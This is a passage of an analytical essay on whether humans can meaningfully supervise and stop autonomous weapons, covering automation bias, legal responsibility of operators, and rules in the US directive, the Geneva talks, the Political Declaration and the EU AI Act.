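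Heller argues that giving such people a supervisory role adds problems. They trust the machine too much or too little, and they can't stay alert for hours or switch from idleness to intense concentration in a few seconds. He expects over-trust to worsen as machines improve, and swarms to make supervision impossible. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which relies on the people who program and activate weapons in the "cooler moments" before combat. In his view, a human still decides to kill, because a human determines which kinds of people and objects the weapon will attack.

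Heller is right that a human supervisor may not make a weapon safer and can even make it less safe, but he is too pessimistic about training. Although warnings achieve little, as he says, seeing the software fail made trainees in the process-control experiment check it more thoroughly.

Heller also assumes more than he shows about decisions made calmly before combat. The people who certify a weapon can trust its test results too much, just as an operator can trust its labels too much. Outdated data, the likely cause of the strike on the school in Minab, can mislead even planners who have plenty of time. And one wrong choice in the programming affects every attack the weapon makes, while a tired operator's mistake affects a few. Heller could still reply that certifiers have time to test, consult and correct, which an operator on the warship does not. That is plausible, but the naval study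 can't confirm it because it didn't compare decisions made in combat with decisions made beforehand.

### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument Heller's claim that machines will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but they still object to weapons that attack without human control. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but don't oblige them to, so a soldier can always decline. A machine that follows its instructions perfectly will always use all the force the law allows.

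The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky take their main illustration from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who retells a story by George Orwell about the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He was allowed to shoot but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". He admitted that he was also a poor shot. Shany and Shereshevsky say that the possibility of such a decision is part of human dignity and keeps some humanity in war.

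Heller answers arguments from compassion by saying that soldiers also kill out of anger and fear, and that an honest calculation has to include the civilians who die as a result. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they are defending soldiers' freedom to choose, whatever the motive, and that its value doesn't depend on reducing the number of deaths. This avoids Heller's calculation but makes their argument harder to weigh. They say it makes autonomous weapons harder to justify by their results, but they don't say it makes this impossible, so saving enough civilian lives might still justify the weapons. Their evidence that soldiers use this freedom consists of a few memorable stories, and nobody knows how often it happens.

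Their definition of meaningful human control includes a human on the loop, so a stop control can preserve some of the freedom to show mercy, though much less than a rifle does. Orwell spared the man by doing nothing. An operator on the loop would have to notice that the man was holding up his trousers, feel sympathy for him and press a button before the weapon fired. With two seconds left, nobody would see more than the label "combatant". The argument also has little force for a gun that shoots down missiles, since a missile cannot be shown mercy.

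### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about why human control is worth having. Heller values it only if it leads to fewer wrongful deaths, while Shany and Shereshevsky value it in itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini base their case mainly on duties, such as respect for human dignity, although they also expect human control to slow the pace of war and reduce the risk that machines on opposing sides start a war by accident. When better software makes so few errors that its crew has almost none to catch, as in the earlier example, Heller can count this as progress, but Shany and Shereshevsky can't count it as a gain in control.

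Automation bias is a problem whether a stop control is meant to save lives or to keep a human choice in the act of killing. A crew that follows the machine's wrong labels will save few lives, and a crew that agrees with every label out of habit is no longer making a choice. More accurate software solves only the first problem, because an operator who approves a thousand correct attacks without thinking still hasn't made a decision about each one.

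The other question is whether an earlier decision can replace a later one. If the aim is to prevent wrongful deaths, the answer depends partly on facts: how quickly the situation changes, how much the commander could foresee, and how likely an operator is to notice the change and act. A short attack on an empty stretch of desert may need nobody watching, but a nine-hour search near a town needs someone. If that operator is unlikely to notice anything, it may be better not to launch. Better forecasts don't help those who value the choice itself. A commander can order the weapon to spare anyone who surrenders, but can't foresee a case like the man with the trousers.

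### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human operator of a mostly automated system can take the blame for an accident they had little control over. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She developed the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

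A stop control could easily create a moral crumple zone. After a wrong attack, the army can point out that a person had a working button and didn't press it, even if that person had only two seconds to decide or had been trained to trust the system. It is unfair to blame someone for failing to stop an attack if they lacked the information or time to recognise that it was wrong, so the conditions for meaningful control are also conditions for fair blame.

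Operators can still be at fault. Some have the evidence in front of them, enough time and proper training, and still don't look. Excusing them too would remove a reason for operators to pay attention. The Patriot cases fit Elish's pattern only in part, because neither the operators nor anyone else was formally blamed.

An operator who trusts a weapon's mistaken identification of a target is likely to escape criminal liability. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, imagines a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle. Its operator either approves the attack or declines to override it. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. An operator who believed the identification did not know that the people in the car were civilians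 and did not intend to attack civilians. If the operator was on the loop, meaning that the drone would attack unless stopped, it is also unclear whether failing to press a button amounts to "directing an attack".

An honest mistake excuses the operator even if it was unreasonable, though a court may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. The crime of causing excessive civilian harm is no easier to prove, because the accused must have judged that the harm would be excessive. But an operator who recognises the machine's error and deliberately lets the attack go ahead could be guilty of a war crime.

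The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a broader standard, recklessness, which covers a person who foresees that civilians may be hit and accepts the risk. That could include an operator who suspected the label was wrong, but not one who trusted the machine completely. Only negligence, which some national laws might use, would cover an operator who should have seen the risk but didn't.

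This gives operators a bad incentive, because the more completely they trust the machine, the safer they are from conviction. An operator who looks closely, has doubts and still lets the attack proceed is more exposed. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has suggested treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, so that operators could not protect themselves by refusing to look. Coco notes that the International Criminal Court has not endorsed this reading in any of its cases.

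Commanders are also hard to hold criminally responsible. The law is usually interpreted as making them liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, so if automation bias means that the operator committed no crime, the commander isn't liable either. A state can still pay compensation, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this can't replace criminal trials, which punish individuals and declare that what they did was wrong. Heller thinks critics exaggerate the gap in responsibility and sees no significant difference in this respect between autonomous weapons and human soldiers.

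Coco suggests that lawmakers consider new offences with lower sentences than those for intentional crimes. These could be based on negligence or on strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. He also suggests making operators explain why they approved an attack or chose not to veto it. This is feasible for a planned strike but not for an air-defence crew with seconds to act. Strict liability would make Elish's crumple zone part of the law, because operators who had no chance of seeing the error would be convicted as well as those who never looked for it.

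Negligence is a fairer standard because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have done if they had seen the same screen and had the same two seconds to decide. But a reasonable member of a Patriot crew in 2003, trained to trust the system without question, might well have fired. In such a case, a negligence law would do more good if it also applied to the officers who knew about the system's errors and did not train the crews to expect them.

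## What do military and international rules require of a stop control?

No treaty in force requires that a person be able to stop an autonomous weapon once it is active. The US Defense Department's internal rules require a way to deactivate one, but they don't mention automation bias. The European Union's AI Act is law and covers both stop buttons and automation bias, but it excludes military systems.

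### What the laws of war already require

The closest existing duty falls on the people carrying out an attack rather than on their weapons. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires them to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The protocol binds the states that joined it, and the United States and Turkey have not. The Red Cross considers the duty customary law, which would bind them too.

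If an operator believes a wrong label, the error never "becomes apparent", so automation bias can keep the duty from arising. The same article also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand, and an operator who only reads the label may break that rule. Neither rule requires weapons to be recallable.

Treaties on mines require some weapons to stop themselves without any action by an operator. Under a 1907 Hague convention, navies may lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines become harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them. States now discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A 1996 protocol to that convention requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120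 days. Engineers can test whether a mine meets those figures.

### The US directive

The most detailed rules on stop controls are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It binds the armed forces and the department's civilian offices, but because it is an internal order, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

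The directive mainly requires designers to let commanders or operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Its glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not this phrase. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and for some weapons a commander's decision to switch the weapon on might count as enough judgment.

Under the directive, an operator-supervised weapon, which has a human on the loop, must give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator must therefore be able to act in time, so a stop button alone is not enough. The requirement covers what the design should make possible, not how often crews stop the weapon in time, and the directive does not define how much damage is unacceptable.

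The screens and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators are trained, and regularly review whether the training teaches the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions.

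Some of these rules would have helped the Patriot crews in 2003. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director didn't realise that a launcher at "ready" would fire by itself. The rule on screens addresses this kind of confusion. The crews had also never learned that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, so their training would not have met the current standard.

But feedback on the system's status is not evidence about the target. The operator on the warship could see that the radar and launchers were working and still not know that the track was an airliner. The directive calls for data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, but they could be engineers who review the system months before anyone uses it.

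The directive does not mention automation bias by name. Its glossary lists "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, which could cover a crew that trusts a wrong label. A tester could therefore look for the bias, but the directive doesn't require anyone to.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials must verify that the interfaces, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military needs.

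Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from both reviews if they attack only objects and defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone. For bases and crewed ships and vehicles, the exemption covers attacks that are "time-critical" or large enough to overwhelm the defence. Operators are least able to use a stop control well in those conditions. The most senior officials therefore do not have to review whether supervision works for the weapons that are hardest to supervise.

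The department has a reasonable case for the exemption because these weapons have a narrow purpose and must still meet the requirements for testing, screens, training and legal review. But the Patriot shootdowns show that a defensive weapon can attack the wrong target.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department, now called the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which recommended that it tighten often-confused terms such as "operator-supervised". The department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version on 13 August.

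No public report of a new version had appeared by early December. One may still exist, because the department doesn't announce every change. In April, for example, it approved a revised doctrine on how the military chooses targets but did not publish it.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates actions. It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in effect from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

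The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI outputs without human control, according to a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. If the translation is accurate, human control is meant to remedy over-reliance, even though humans are the ones who rely too much on the AI.

Congress may write stricter rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require weapons to allow supervision, with ways to intervene or terminate and a fail-safe for manual control. The bill would also require that controllers receive adequate monitoring data, that systems record how they selected targets, and that the department collect reports of failures and near misses.

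The near-miss reports could be the most useful part because they would include errors that crews caught, which the public record on Patriot lacks. Target selection records would show which targets the machine proposed, but not whether the operator looked at them.

The department's testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request proposes cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If it fails, the ideas could return. Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, is in line to chair the committee from January, and he co-wrote the earlier bill on which the committee based these provisions.

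### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair updated as talks progressed. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), had no legal force, and states had accepted its wording only provisionally.

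It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use of these weapons complies with international law. States "should" ensure this through measures including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Another measure is to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.

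Because the clause says "and/or", a state could meet it with a loitering munition that nobody can recall but that has a timer to destroy it after an hour. The draft also left "timely" undefined. For the drone flying at 300 km/h in the earlier example, the last moment to press the button in time would come before the operator had begun to judge the target.

Under a separate clause, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other clauses called for understandable interfaces and for training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The draft was therefore more explicit about the problem than the US directive is, but the clause on bias specified no method or minimum result.

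The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, according to an automatic transcript. He said the report keeps a requirement for control and human judgement, along with measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. He mentioned neither deactivation nor automation bias, so his summary doesn't show whether those two clauses remain in the report. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

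Shortly before the adoption, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey referred to a paragraph 36D on mission parameters that a human has authorised. The December draft had a similar clause in its list of control measures, next to the one on deactivation, so at least part of that list seems to have survived. Turkey also listed several paragraphs that use the word "must". Paragraph 36 was not among them, so the control measures are probably still things that states "should" do, although Turkey called its list incomplete.

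The chair also clarified that the text covers weapons based on what they can do, not what their designers built them for. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself is therefore covered even if it has a stop button. The text covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general class, but not one that attacks a particular formation chosen by people. On this reading, the rules would cover the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia if, as investigators believe, it chose the propane tanks. They would not cover a drone that steers itself in the last seconds towards a vehicle its operator designated.

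States disagree about what they accepted. Turkey stated for the record that the wording on control and human judgement creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told the later meeting that each state should decide the forms and methods of control for itself. On Russia's view, a government could decide that a two-second veto is enough.

The Review Conference that received the report ended early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two more years, and they are to recommend in 2028 whether their text should become binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reports. The mandate uses "elaborate" because some countries rejected "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that draws on Reuters and The Guardian. The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding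 text.

### The Political Declaration, the Red Cross and Britain

The United States has promoted a non-binding alternative since 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". They should also have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system.

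The declaration thus sets a higher standard on automation bias than the directive that governs the American armed forces. But it relies on training alone, which has a mixed record, and it is not legally binding.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning those that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use, together with effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". A stop control would be one requirement among several, much as it is for a factory press. After the conference in November, the organisation said that states had missed an opportunity.

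British policy is less specific. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in 2022, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. It does not insist on real-time supervision because it thinks this could needlessly limit some defences. For example, a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may have to open fire faster than any person can react. The ministry is right that a stop control adds little at that speed, but the policy then depends on people having set good limits beforehand. Britain welcomed the experts' report in September, and The Guardian later listed Britain among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

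### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that screen job applicants or help the police. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard or reverse it. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

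Under the article, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because someone can know about the bias and still trust a wrong label. Other provisions are stronger. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

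These rules do not apply to a system that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same image-recognition software could fall under the act if a police force used it to identify suspects. The legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the better framework for weapons, but international law has no equivalent of Article 14.

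The article would also need changes before it could apply to air defence, because a ship's missile defence has no safe state while a missile is approaching. An employer, by contrast, can safely stop a system that screens job applicants and read the applications later.

### What could an inspector check?

| Text | Legal force | Does it require a stop control? | Does it require that people can use it well? |
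|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binding on its parties | No, only a duty to call off an attack once an error is apparent | Not expressly |
| Department of Defense directive | Binding within the department | Yes, for operator-supervised weapons | Yes, through screens and training |
| Senate draft, June 2026 | None unless enacted | Yes | Partly, through monitoring data |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | None | No, self-destruction can replace it | Yes, including measures against automation bias |
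| Political Declaration | None | Only as an example of a safeguard | Yes, through training |
| Red Cross position | None | Yes | Yes, supervision must be effective |
| British policy, 2022 | Government policy | No | Involvement must be "meaningful" |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but not on military systems | Yes | Yes, including awareness of automation bias |

An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a weapon has a stop control and how quickly it works. Testing whether a crew can use it well requires trials with planted errors and a standard for judging the results. The Senate draft would add testing criteria, but none of the other texts sets a minimum share of errors the operator must catch or a minimum time the operator must have to decide.

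States accepted figures of this kind in the rule on scattered mines. A comparable rule might require serving crews to catch 80 of 100 errors planted in a simulator while wrongly stopping no more than 2 per cent of correct attacks. It would be harder to enforce than the rule on mines, because an army could plant easy errors or test its best crew. Armies would also resist publishing the results, because an enemy could learn from them how often a defence fails its operators. The December draft encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, and Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the final text requires states to share source code or training data.

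Of these rules, the AI Act gives outsiders the most power to check compliance. Many providers assess their own compliance, but they must keep technical documentation, and national authorities can demand to see it and impose fines. The US directive leaves the department to check its own compliance.

The Pentagon has an uneven record on a related set of rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The monitoring guideline comes from a 2021 memo rather than the directive, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.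 But without monitoring after deployment, the department cannot find out how often operators catch a weapon's mistakes. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people and had filled three of those posts as of February.
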